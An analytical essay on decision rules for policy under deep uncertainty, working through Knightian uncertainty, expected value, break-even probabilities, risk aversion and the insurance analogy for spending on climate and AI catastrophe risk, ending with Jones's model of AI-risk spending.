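# Decision rules for policy on long-run technological risks under deep uncertainty

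## Deep uncertainty and the policy choice

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options without knowing what each will lead to. Governments need such a rule for technological hazards that may lie decades ahead, such as a destabilised climate or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Precautions against either cost money now, and nobody can establish how likely the catastrophe is. The money may be wasted if the catastrophe never comes, but the loss may be permanent if it does and no one has prepared.

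Economists, philosophers and policy analysts disagree about how to choose policies under deep uncertainty. Some treat precaution as insurance, worth buying when the loss, weighted by its probability, exceeds the price. Others look for rules that work without one agreed probability, such as guarding against the worst case, keeping the largest possible regret small, or picking a policy that does tolerably well across many futures. Still others would wait and learn more. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly the decision maker doesn't know, which writers describe with several overlapping terms.

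### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The standard distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He considered uncertainty measurable if people can group similar cases and know how often each outcome occurs in the group. They can calculate these frequencies for a fair die and estimate them from past records for house fires. An insurance company cannot predict which houses will burn, but it knows roughly how many will, so by covering enough houses it turns an unpredictable loss into a regular expense.

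Many important decisions have no group of similar past cases from which to calculate a probability. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. He will estimate how the expansion will turn out and may put his confidence in that estimate at, say, 70%. The decision is so nearly unique that nobody can check this figure against past cases, even though it looks like a probability. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty.

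Knight was less absolute about this than the label suggests. He allowed every gradation between the two kinds. He also conceded that in a decision taken entirely on its own the distinction makes no difference to conduct, because people turn their opinion into a fraction and treat it like any other odds. And the one decision he could imagine an intelligent person treating as wholly isolated was a decision with a whole fortune, or a life, at stake. Taken literally, this puts catastrophes among the cases where his distinction matters least, which is awkward for anyone who cites Knight in support of special rules for them. (He was mostly describing how people do act, though, and how they ought to act is a further matter.)

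John Maynard Keynes reached a similar conclusion through philosophy. In a treatise on probability, also published in 1921, he argued that many probabilities have no numerical value. Zappia (2023), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, reads this as permission to use intervals instead of single numbers. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, stresses that for Keynes measurable risk was the special case and uncertainty came in degrees. Keynes's most famous lines on the subject came later, in *The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937), where he ranked examples by how uncertain they were. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy was slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately so. He counted the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention as fully uncertain, writing that "we simply do not know."

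People have to act despite deep uncertainty, and Keynes described the conventions they use to do so. One is to treat the present as a guide to the future and ignore changes they know nothing about. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) gives a modern example, the assumption that AI will do no horrific harm because past innovations did none. Keynes thought such conventions flimsy, and Sunstein agrees.

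For regulators, Sunstein distinguishes two kinds of Knightian uncertainty, which he defines as a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The uncertainty is *bounded* when they know a range, for example that the probability of some harm is between 10% and 20%, but know nothing about where in that range it falls. It is *pure* when they don't know even a range. The difference is one of degree, since a range of 1.99% to 2% is close to ordinary risk and a range of 1% to 99% is close to pure uncertainty.

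Ignorance is a worse condition, in which nobody knows even what kinds of harm are possible or how large they might be. The economists Heal and Millner (2014) give an example in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*. A warming climate might disrupt the large-scale circulation of the Atlantic Ocean, but they report that researchers did not recognise this possibility until the 1990s. An analyst who carefully listed climate outcomes before then would have left it out and had no way to notice the omission.

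The economist Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty, holding that we may treat people as if they assign a probability to every conceivable event. Someone who drives because flying seems dangerous, for example, has revealed something about the odds they assume. Sunstein replies that a choice shows what the chooser believed without showing whether the belief had any grounds. He notes that an observer could work out subjective probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about passing cars, yet the dogs still face uncertainty. This reply seems right, but it does not settle how one ought to choose. A follower of Savage can agree that a probability is poorly grounded and still hold that a consistent chooser needs one.

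Sunstein also limits his own claim. He thinks pure uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation, since officials can usually defend some range of probabilities, perhaps 1% to 5% for a catastrophic outcome. Regulators therefore probably face a wide range more often than pure uncertainty.

### Deep uncertainty

The newer term "deep uncertainty" is used mainly in policy analysis, and much of the work on it comes from RAND, an American research institute. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how the system works, the probabilities to assign to its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. A model here is any account of how actions lead to results, from a rough causal story to a large computer simulation. The definition is wider than Knight's category because it covers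 disagreement as well as doubt about the model itself. If experts are each confident in a different number, the government they advise is still deeply uncertain.

Other writers use the term more narrowly. The legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, applies it to harms whose probability nobody can quantify with reasonable confidence. The econometricians Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, treat it as a synonym for Knightian uncertainty and "ambiguity", where a decision maker can list the possibilities but puts no probabilities on them. Like RAND's, these usages describe a gap in factual knowledge. The parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the model linking actions to outcomes or the probabilities to put into it.

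Disagreement about values differs from uncertainty about facts because evidence alone would not remove it. The choice of discount rate, the rate at which analysts mark down future benefits against present costs, involves both. Heal and Millner point out that two economists may choose different rates because they forecast different economic growth or because they give different weight to the welfare of future generations. Better forecasts would help only with the disagreement about growth.

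Long-run technological risks have almost every feature that produces deep uncertainty. The most obvious is the lack of a historical record. Farber notes that the catastrophes in question are either unprecedented, as with runaway AI and climate tipping points, or extremely rare, as with global pandemics from novel viruses. Analysts therefore cannot estimate their probabilities from past frequencies, as insurers do for house fires. Sunstein adds a separate cause of uncertainty, that harm may arise from parts of a system interacting in ways no one can foresee. In such a system, a history without disasters is weak evidence of safety, because the harmful combination may not have occurred yet.

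Experts may disagree about the model even when they have plenty of data. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, is among the most studied quantities in climate science. Yet Heal and Millner compare some twenty published probability distributions for it that differ a good deal. Some research teams relied on evidence from the distant past, some on the cooling after large volcanic eruptions, and some on twentieth-century thermometer records. Pooling all the data would not end the dispute, because scientists have many climate models, do not agree on which is best, and cannot experiment on a copy of the Earth to settle the question.

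The distributions were consistent on some points, such as that a climate sensitivity below 1°C is very unlikely. They differed mainly at the high end. Disagreement there matters most for a policy meant to prevent catastrophe, because high sensitivities are the most likely to cause one.

Some of the harms would be permanent or nearly so. Farber cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, on tipping points with largely irreversible consequences and on effects of this century's emissions that may last at least 10,000 years. Sunstein observes that as knowledge grows, ignorance can turn into uncertainty and uncertainty into risk, which is a reason to delay. But delay can itself lead to deaths, and an agency that wants to compare its costs and benefits lacks the same information it would be waiting for. That information may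 also come too late, since the most convincing evidence of an unprecedented hazard might be the disaster itself. Heal and Millner judged in 2014 that most of the uncertainties in climate science had not shrunk significantly in two decades, and they concluded that governments would have to set policy using the estimates they had.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed responding to this uncertainty by asking which actions today are consistent with long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. A forecast can be badly wrong in many respects without changing which of two policies is better, while a small error in a factor that matters to the choice can reverse it. Identifying the errors that matter therefore requires setting out the choice explicitly.

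### The parts of a decision

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, a decision maker picks one of a set of *options* without controlling which of several *states of the world* holds. Each state is a complete way things might turn out. Every pairing of an option with a state produces an *outcome*, and a *utility* function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Dominitz and Manski call this number welfare and write it *w*(*c*, *s*), for option *c* in state *s*. Heal and Millner recount Savage's example of buying an umbrella, which leaves the owner dry and happy if it rains and irritated by a useless burden if it is sunny.

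The decision maker wants to pick the option with the highest utility in the true state, but nobody knows which state is true. The decision maker must therefore list the possible states in advance. In this sense, as Dominitz and Manski remark, the theory deals with "known unknowns". It can help under risk and Knightian uncertainty, but largely not under ignorance, because a state that no one has thought of cannot be on the list.

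Nearly all researchers agree that decision makers should rule out *dominated* options. An option is dominated if some other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Knowingly choosing it would make no sense, whatever the probabilities are. Dominitz and Manski add the condition that finding the dominated options requires no resources.

The agreement ends there because the best option usually changes from one state of the world to the next, so no option is best in every state. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting". After ruling out the dominated options, a policymaker needs a further principle to choose among the rest. One principle is to assign probabilities to the states and choose the option with the best average outcome. Maximin chooses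 the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest shortfall from the best achievable outcome in any state is smallest. Dominitz and Manski hold that decision theory does not rank these principles as more or less intelligent.

### An invented example

A small table with invented numbers shows how the rules differ. A society starts with wealth of 100, and a catastrophe would cost it 80. It can spend 2 on a precaution that may not work, or it can wait and spend nothing.

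| State of the world | Precaution | Wait | Probability, where a rule needs one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 98 | 100 | 98% |
| Hazard that precaution stops | 98 | 20 | 1% |
| Hazard that precaution does not stop | 18 | 20 | 1% |

In the unluckiest case, the entry of 18, the society gives up 2 for the precaution and still loses 80. Three states are enough for the rules to lead to different choices, though a more realistic table would have many more states and a precaution that reduced the damage without preventing it.

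Neither option dominates. Wait is better by 2 if there is no hazard or if there is one that the precaution fails to stop. Precaution is better by 78 if it stops the hazard. A second precaution that costs 5 and protects no better would yield 95, 95 and 15. This is worse than the cheaper precaution in every row, so everyone would reject it without asking about probabilities.

This makes dominance look safer than it is, because the result depends on which states the table includes. Dominitz and Manski warn that an unrealistically short list of states will make some options look dominated when they are not. Someone who thinks no precaution could work might delete the middle row, leaving Wait with 100 and 20 and Precaution with 98 and 18. Precaution is then dominated, even though no one has assigned any probabilities. A sceptic and an advocate of precaution may therefore believe that they disagree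 about odds when they actually disagree about which states to include.

With the full table and the stated probabilities, the most familiar rule is to compare *expected values*. The expected value of an option is its average outcome, with each outcome weighted by the probability of its state:

Precaution: 0.98 × 98 + 0.01 × 98 + 0.01 × 18 = 97.2

Wait: 0.98 × 100 + 0.01 × 20 + 0.01 × 20 = 98.4

Wait has the higher expected value, by 1.2. The precaution costs 2 in every state and saves 80 in only one, which has a probability of 1%, so its average benefit is 0.8. This calculation uses wealth as the measure of utility, so a fall from 100 to 20 counts as exactly eighty times as bad as the loss of one unit. A society that had lost four-fifths of its wealth might well consider the loss worse than that.

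The averaging also has a more natural meaning for an insurer than for a government. Across thousands of insured houses, the average is roughly what the company will pay out per house. A society that faces one catastrophe will end up with 98 or 18 if it takes the precaution and 100 or 20 if it waits, but never with the averages of 97.2 or 98.4. Expected value may still be the right guide to a single choice, but justifying that requires an argument that doesn't rest on the insurer's experience.

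The column of probabilities poses a larger difficulty. Suppose the experts will say only that the chance of a hazard the precaution would stop is between 1% and 5%, the kind of range Sunstein expects regulators to be able to defend. At 1%, the figures are those above. At 5%, with the extra four points taken from the probability of no hazard, Precaution still has an expected value of 97.2, because it yields 98 whether there is no hazard or one it would stop. Wait drops to 95.2. The ranking reverses within this seemingly narrow range, at what economists call the break-even probability, where the precaution's expected benefit equals its cost.

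## The insurance argument

The most common case for paying now treats precaution as insurance. Homeowners buy fire cover without expecting a fire, and advocates of precaution think a government should approach a technological catastrophe in the same way. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The catastrophe would cause a very large loss.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. The precaution lowers that probability.
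4. The precaution costs little compared with the loss.
5. Therefore the government should buy the precaution, even if the catastrophe will probably not happen.

In this loose form the conclusion does not follow. The example table satisfies every premise, since the precaution halves a 2% hazard for a fortieth of the loss, and expected value still favours Wait. The fault lies in the fourth premise. A cost can be tiny compared with a loss and still be too high, if the precaution makes the loss only slightly less likely. (Minimax regret, which uses no probabilities, would favour the precaution whenever the averted loss was more than twice the cost.)

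To repair the argument, multiply the loss by the reduction in its probability before comparing it with the cost. The precaution is worth buying if

cost < reduction in probability × loss

Dividing both sides by the loss shows that the break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss, which in the example is 2/80, or 2.5%. The table gives the same figure. With probability *p*, the precaution stops a hazard and leaves the society 78 better off than waiting would. Otherwise it leaves the society 2 worse off. The two options tie when 78*p* = 2(1 − *p*), or *p* = 2.5%.

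This *p* is the probability that the precaution averts a loss, which can be much lower than the probability of a catastrophe. If the precaution stops only half of all catastrophes, the probability of a catastrophe must reach 5% before the purchase breaks even. An official who compares a 4% risk of catastrophe with the break-even *p* of 2.5% will buy a precaution that isn't worth its price.

### A threshold instead of a forecast

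The repaired argument requires the government to judge only whether the probability of an avertable catastrophe is above or below 2.5%, which is much less demanding than a forecast. Three advisers who put the probability at 3%, 10% and 40% disagree greatly, and each thinks the catastrophe will probably not happen, but all three should recommend the precaution. Two others who put it at 0.01% and 2% should both recommend waiting, although one figure is two hundred times the other.

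Some popular accounts go further and leave out probability altogether. UnHerd's *Why we need to remember Martin Weitzman*, an appreciation of an economist who compared climate policy to fire insurance, attributes what people spend on insurance to how ruinous a fire would be, not to how likely it is. This can't be right, because a homeowner with a yearly fire risk of one in a hundred would pay far more for cover than one with a risk of one in a million, even if their houses were identical.

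Regulators can use the same threshold reasoning, called break-even analysis, when they know only a range for a rule's benefits. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation, perhaps on cybersecurity, that costs $100 million and brings between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits. The regulation should clearly go ahead, even though nobody can say which part of the range is more likely. In a second example, a new technology does $500 million of harm and brings between $600 million and $500 billion in benefits, so a ban would be a mistake.

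These are easy cases, because the benefits exceed the costs at both ends of the range and no probability is needed. Sunstein admits that the method fails in harder cases. He imagines a technology with benefits of $900 million and a wide range of exceptionally serious harms to which no one can assign probabilities. Regulators could still calculate a threshold. If the harm were $900 billion, for instance, a ban would break even at a probability of 0.1%. But they would have no grounds for placing the true probability above or below 0.1%, so the threshold would not help them decide. The range of 1% to 5% in the example table creates a milder version of this problem, because it extends both above and below 2.5%.

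Where the threshold settles the matter, it can favour a policy that the most credible theory would not. The political theorist Matthew Rendall thinks policy debates often go wrong on this point, because people try to work out which theory is most likely to be true and then do whatever would be best if it were. His workshop draft *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017) gives the example of a doctor choosing between two drugs for moderate acne. One will relieve the acne without curing it. The other has a 90% chance of clearing it up and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The second drug would probably produce the best outcome, but the doctor should obviously prescribe the first.

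Rendall also gives a numerical example about fire insurance. A policy costs $200 a year, and the homeowner values its payout at $500,000. One adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The owner thinks the first adviser has a 60% chance of being right. On that adviser's estimate, the policy is worth only $50. But the average of the two estimates, weighted by the owner's confidence in each adviser, is 0.046%, which makes the policy worth $230. The owner should therefore buy it, even though he finds the first adviser more credible.

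Rendall's total is $229.91 because he subtracts the premium from the payout. But the owner pays the premium whether or not there is a fire, so his expected gain is about $30. The break-even probability is 200/500,000, or 0.04%, and the average probability exceeds this as long as the owner gives the pessimist more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

### From house fires to climate and AI

Rendall takes the two advisers from the economist Martin Weitzman and quotes his wording of the fire-insurance comparison, which is the best known. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) imagined one adviser who considers fire insurance unnecessary because so few houses of that kind burn down, and another who considers complete cover essential. If both seem equally credible, he asked, "should you flip a coin to decide what to do"?

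Weitzman's work on extreme warming includes a theorem under which the willingness to pay to avoid a catastrophe can grow without limit. The economist William Nordhaus was one of his critics. As Rendall summarises the objection, a catastrophe would require an improbably sensitive climate, improbably high damages and improbably complacent governments. Weitzman replied that a policymaker who gave each side a 50% chance of being right should still lean towards his conclusions, because wrongly dismissing the risk would be much worse than wrongly guarding against it.

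Weitzman thought the main purpose of limiting greenhouse gases might be to insure against catastrophic warming. To estimate how much protection limits would provide, he fitted two probability distributions to the same central estimates of how strongly the climate responds. As warming becomes more extreme, its probability falls quickly in the thin-tailed distribution and slowly in the fat-tailed one. He used both to calculate the chance of extreme eventual warming at different concentrations of greenhouse gases, measured in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide equivalent.

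| Eventual warming | Distribution | At 500 ppm | At 700 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C or more | Fat-tailed | 6.5% | 25% |
| 5°C or more | Thin-tailed | 2.0% | 29% |
| 10°C or more | Fat-tailed | 0.83% | 3.2% |
| 10°C or more | Thin-tailed | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1% |

For warming of 5°C, the choice of distribution makes little difference to the argument. Holding concentrations at 500 ppm instead of 700 lowers the probability of that much warming by 18.5 percentage points on the fat-tailed distribution and by 27 on the thin-tailed one. For 10°C, the reduction is about 2.4 points on the fat-tailed distribution and 0.1 on the thin-tailed one, so a policy that easily passes its break-even point on one assumption could fail badly on the other. Weitzman described this sort of curve-fitting as "little more than conjectural speculation". In a separate paper, *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic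 Climate Damages*, he estimated the value of particular concentration targets as insurance and asked how far conventional assumptions about damage might mislead.

Someone might object that future people will probably be much richer than the present generation, so paying on their behalf takes from the poor to give to the rich. Rendall (2011), in *Climate Change and the Threat of Disaster*, answers with a comparison to life insurance. A worker with a good salary and good prospects expects to leave a large legacy, but if he is killed at work and a market crash wipes out his savings, his family will be penniless. He should buy life insurance even though his heirs will probably be richer than he is. If he finds the premiums hard to afford, he can save less and leave a smaller legacy. Rendall concludes that governments may fairly pass some of the cost of climate policy to later generations, for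 example through public debt.

Rendall bases this argument on minimising expected deprivation, not on maximising total welfare. He calculates expected deprivation from the share of people at risk of falling below a decent standard of living, the probability that they will, and how severe the deprivation would be. This calculation still depends on the probability, so the break-even test still applies, with deprivation in place of money. Rendall cites Nordhaus's estimate that ambitious climate plans would cost about 1.5% of world income.

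The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued for spending on several such hazards in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). In a passage that Rendall quotes, Posner argued that a country need not choose between, say, wider health insurance and protection against catastrophes, because it can have both if it gives up something else. This is a fair reply to someone who always finds a more urgent use for the money, but the precaution still has a cost, and the break-even calculation should include the value of whatever the country gives up.

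Posner also noticed that if every tiny possibility of lasting ruin counted, a society might have to spend everything on preventing catastrophes, apart from a subsistence wage for the scientists and technicians doing the work. The premise that the probability is "not negligible" is meant to block this conclusion, but it sets no threshold for what counts as negligible.

In 2025 and 2026 the argument became prominent in the debate over AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) compared the risks of advanced AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. He estimated that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its annual output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and that many experts put the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade at least that high. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes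 Jones as saying that nobody has to believe the probability is 90% before acting. Even 1%, in his view, would justify economically large measures. *Future-proofing*, a column in the newspaper DT Next, presented general readers with his conclusion that spending at least 1% of national income a year can be justified.

Jones's remark about 90% and 1% is the purest form of the insurance argument. It is persuasive against people who dismiss the danger because they don't expect it to happen. But a 1% risk justifies spending only if the spending would remove a good part of that risk. With the loss and the price in the example table, even removing all of the risk would not justify the spending.

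### The risk premium

These calculations all treat a unit of wealth as equally valuable whether its owner is rich or poor. If that were true, few people would insure their homes, because an insurer has to cover its running costs by charging more than it expects to pay out, so its customers lose money on average. Economists say people buy insurance anyway because they are risk-averse. Losses hurt more the poorer a person becomes, so people will pay more than the expected loss to be rid of a risk. The excess is called the risk premium.

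To measure risk aversion, economists replace wealth with a utility function that rises more slowly as wealth grows. In the most widely used family of functions, the coefficient of relative risk aversion determines how quickly the curve flattens. At 0, the decision maker is risk-neutral and cares only about expected wealth. At 1, utility is the logarithm of wealth, and an extra unit is worth five times as much to a society with 20 units as to one with 100. At 2, it is worth twenty-five times as much.

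Suppose, to simplify the example, that the only hazard has a probability of 1% and that the precaution surely stops it. Without the precaution the society has a 99% chance of keeping 100 and a 1% chance of falling to 20. The most it should pay is the sum *x* that makes it indifferent between paying and taking its chances:

u(100 − *x*) = 0.99 u(100) + 0.01 u(20)

A risk-neutral society should pay at most 0.80, the expected loss. The limit rises to 1.60 with logarithmic utility and to 3.85 with relative risk aversion of 2, so the risk premiums are 0.80 and 3.05. At a price of 2, only the society with risk aversion of 2 would buy.

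The same effect lowers the break-even probability. For a precaution that costs 2 and never fails, it falls from 2.5% under risk neutrality to about 1.3% with logarithmic utility and about 0.5% with risk aversion of 2. If the comparison with insurance holds, advocates of precaution can use it to defend spending several times the expected loss. But the multiple depends heavily on the degree of risk aversion, which Weitzman lists as another important unknown in the economics of extreme warming.

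### Where the comparison breaks down

Household insurance pays out after a fire, but a precaution against a global catastrophe pays nothing if the catastrophe happens anyway. Rendall rejects the idea that governments could buy literal insurance against climate change instead of cutting emissions. He doubts that money could make up for the environmental damage, and even if it could, insurers would be very unlikely to cover all the losses from a worldwide disaster. Weitzman makes a similar point about financial markets. Investors can protect themselves by "shorting" an asset, which means placing a bet that pays if its price falls, but they can't short the planet because no one would be able to pay them after a global collapse.

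Insurers also rely on pooling. A company that covers many houses has fairly steady costs, so it can sell cover for not much more than the expected loss. Damage to the whole planet cannot be pooled this way, because there is no outside group whose premiums could pay for rebuilding.

Pooling also ties an insurer's premium to the probability of a claim, so a homeowner can leave most of the estimating to the company and assume that cover against a rare event will be cheap. Without pooling, the price of a precaution depends on engineering and lost production. Cutting emissions, for example, costs the same whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or one in a million. A government buying precautions therefore has to work out break-even probabilities for itself, which homeowners can often sensibly skip when they buy insurance.

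The precaution may also fail. Rendall concedes that the worst climate outcome is to spend a great deal and still suffer catastrophic warming. MasterResource, a blog that opposes much climate regulation, used this possibility to parody Weitzman's comparison. In the parody, a homeowner learns that arsonists might burn down his house decades from now. The blog asks who would buy an insurance policy that costs 5% of his income every year until then and covers only part of the damage.

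The parody is right that climate policy offers worse terms than ordinary fire insurance, but it does not show that the terms are too bad to accept. Partial cover reduces the loss averted and yearly payments increase the cost, so both raise the break-even probability. Whether the insurance is worth buying then depends on how likely arson is, which the blog leaves out. The blog's 5% premium is also more than three times the 1.5% of income in Nordhaus's estimate.

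Finally, precautions can create dangers of their own. Sunstein points out that very aggressive cuts in emissions would probably raise energy prices, and with them unemployment and poverty, and that eliminating the worst risks of AI would also mean losing large gains in health and safety. Lost benefits should be counted in a precaution's cost, and any new risk of catastrophe should be subtracted from the risk it averts. If the precaution in the example had a 0.5% chance of causing an equal disaster, the loss it averted would need a probability of 3%, instead of 2.5%, for it to break even.

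The insurance argument could not reach a verdict if it had to count every imaginable side effect. Rendall considers the example of emissions cuts that cause a worldwide depression, then militarist governments and finally nuclear war. Nordhaus had warned that people who gave unlimited weight to such possibilities would "drown in a sea of anxiety". Rendall replies that most actions could conceivably end in disaster, but there is usually no more reason to fear acting than not acting. Climate change differs because scientists understand the mechanism and have good reason to think that higher greenhouse gas concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones. He would limit this kind of precaution to a short list of dangers with that kind of support, including nuclear war.

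This seems a reasonable way to keep the argument from justifying everything at once. It is harder to apply to a new technology whose dangers and remedies are poorly understood, and Rendall expects the list to grow as technology develops.

### Insurance and self-protection

Some of these differences affect the risk premium itself, for a reason economists identified long before the climate debate. In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished insurance from self-protection, which is spending that lowers the probability of a loss, such as buying a burglar alarm or getting vaccinated. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter 2024), a survey of later research, quotes their main observation: "Unlike insurance, self-protection does not redistribute income". Insurance moves money from states of the world in which things go well to states in which they go badly. Self-protection costs the same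 in every state and does not reduce the size of the loss if it occurs.

In the example table, a fairly priced insurance policy against the 2% hazard would cost 1.60 and leave the society with 98.40 in all three states, so the worst outcome would rise from 20 to 98.40. The precaution makes ruin less likely but lowers the worst outcome from 20 to 18.

In 1985 Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt proved that more risk-averse people may buy less self-protection, even though it seems to reduce risk. Peter illustrates why with a person who has 200 and faces a 65% chance of losing 100. Paying 30 cuts that chance to 35%. The expected loss falls by 30, the same as the price, so average wealth does not change. Neither does the variance, a standard measure of how widely outcomes spread around their average.

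The payment lowers the worst outcome from 100 to 70. Many risk-averse people particularly dislike added risk at the bottom of the range, a trait economists call downside risk aversion or prudence, and they will turn the offer down. Logarithmic utility has this property, as does every other risk-averse function in the family used here.

The same thing happens in the example. The precaution cuts the probability of losing 80 from 2% to 1%, and the society pays for it in every state, including the one in which it has only 20 left. The most it should pay is now the *x* that solves

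0.99 u(100 − *x*) + 0.01 u(20 − *x*) = 0.98 u(100) + 0.02 u(20)

The table below sets these limits beside those for a precaution that surely stops the only hazard.

| Relative risk aversion | Surely stops a 1% hazard | Cuts a 2% hazard to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 3.85 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 3.83 |
| 10 | 66.64 | 1.48 |

Both precautions remove one percentage point of risk, but one eliminates the risk and the other halves it. A risk-neutral society would pay the same for either, and a moderately risk-averse society would pay fairly similar amounts. A society with risk aversion of 10 would give up as much as two-thirds of its wealth to be certain of avoiding the catastrophe, but would pay less to halve its chance than a society with logarithmic utility would. As risk aversion rises further, the most a society would pay to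 halve the chance tends to zero.

At risk aversion of 10, a unit of wealth is worth almost ten million times as much to a society with 20 units as to one with 100, so the decision depends almost entirely on the catastrophe. The precaution halves the probability of catastrophe, but each unit spent on it reduces the 20 that would remain if the catastrophe happened anyway. As risk aversion increases, that loss comes to outweigh the benefit of the lower probability. At the actual price of 2, societies with risk aversion of 2 or 4 would buy the precaution, while risk-neutral, logarithmic and extremely risk-averse societies would decline it.

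Later researchers looked for conditions under which the expected link between risk aversion and self-protection holds. Peter reports a result by W. Henry Chiu, who found that greater risk aversion raises the willingness to pay for a given reduction in probability if the initial probability of loss is below a threshold. A catastrophe's low probability doesn't guarantee that this condition is met, because the threshold depends on the decision maker's preferences, including a dislike of adding risk to already bad outcomes. In the example, the link stops holding somewhere between risk aversion of 4 and 10, even though the initial probability is only 2%.

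George Sweeney and Randolph Beard proved the more discouraging result that no two people who maximise expected utility can be ranked by how cautious they are across all forms of self-protection. For any pair, the first person would invest more in some protective technology, and the second would invest more in another. So the claim that society is risk-averse cannot on its own justify spending more on precautions.

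Unreliable safeguards make the relationship still less predictable. Briys, Schlesinger and Schulenburg (1991), in *Reliability of Risk Management*, examined insurers that might go bankrupt and sprinklers or alarms that might not work, and found that such failures significantly affect how people should manage risk. Ordinary insurance can also make the worst case worse, because a buyer whose insurer is bankrupt when the claim arrives bears the loss and has also paid the premium.

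### The argument without the comparison

Defenders can reply that their argument never depended on insurance in the strict sense. Rendall recommends choosing the policy with the highest expected value, and he uses fire insurance to show that people can sensibly pay for protection against something they do not believe will happen. Weitzman likewise uses his two advisers to illustrate that some errors are worse than others. On this reading, it doesn't matter that a precaution pays no compensation or that the risk can't be pooled across planets. The chance that a precaution will fail or create new dangers does matter, but it only makes the reduction in probability smaller, so the break-even formula doesn't change.

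This reply rescues the argument, but defenders who rely on expected loss can no longer cite the ordinary homeowner, who willingly pays more than the expected loss, as proof that a government should do the same. Household insurance seems obviously wise because people are risk-averse, and it would usually fail a test of expected value. Rendall's homeowner passes that test only because his policy costs $200 and has an expected payout of $230, and an insurer who shared his beliefs would lose money on those terms.

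A defender of the insurance argument could keep part of the risk premium. With risk aversion of 2, the society in the example should pay up to 3.04 for its unreliable precaution, nearly four times the expected benefit. But the defender has to argue for that specific degree of risk aversion and show that the precaution is reliable enough to justify a premium.

On expected loss alone, the precaution in the example is not worth buying if the chance of averting the catastrophe is 1%, but it is worth buying if the chance is 3%. Advocates of large spending on AI safety therefore have to show that the chance is high enough to justify the spending, which they cannot do by pointing only to the size of the loss. Gilson reports that when Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending was zero in about a third of them, because either the risk was negligible or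 the spending would not have reduced it.

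## Estimates of how much to spend on precaution

To apply the break-even formula, a government needs a figure for the size of the loss. If the loss is the death of a whole population, economists can take that figure from everyday safety regulation. Jones did this in his 2025 estimate of how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction.

### The value of a statistical life

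Safety regulators routinely weigh money against lives. Suppose a safer car design would prevent one death among 100,000 drivers, and each driver would pay $100 for it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death, without knowing whose. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It measures how people trade money against small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death. American agencies use a value of about $10 million.

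Jones calculates that at that value, a person should pay up to $100,000 to eliminate a 1% risk of dying entirely. That is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000. But the payment protects perhaps forty remaining years of life, and people can spread it out. If the danger will strike once in the next ten to twenty years, the payment comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year.

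Jones supports these large numbers with his comparison to Covid-19, though he does not claim the 4% of GDP the country gave up was the right amount. In 2020 he and two co-authors estimated that society would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming an early mortality figure of 0.44%.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that Covid killed identifiable people and that the costs of fighting it were well defined. Existential risk from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money would buy. He also suggests a comparison with climate change. Its trends are more predictable and its catastrophes more concrete than AI's, yet the United States spends only about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on mitigation and prevention. Both comparisons describe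 what a country has spent, which may be too much or too little.

### Jones's model

In Jones's model, a typical person has income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk, and consumes the rest. Extinction strikes at the end of the period with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*

where *V* is the value of life after the danger has passed and β discounts it to the present. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs exactly as much in lost consumption as it gains in expected future life. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three factors, with *s* as the share of income spent:

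*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. Consumption per person was about $56,000 in 2023, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of it. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, both of which Jones considers cautious, the result is

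0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

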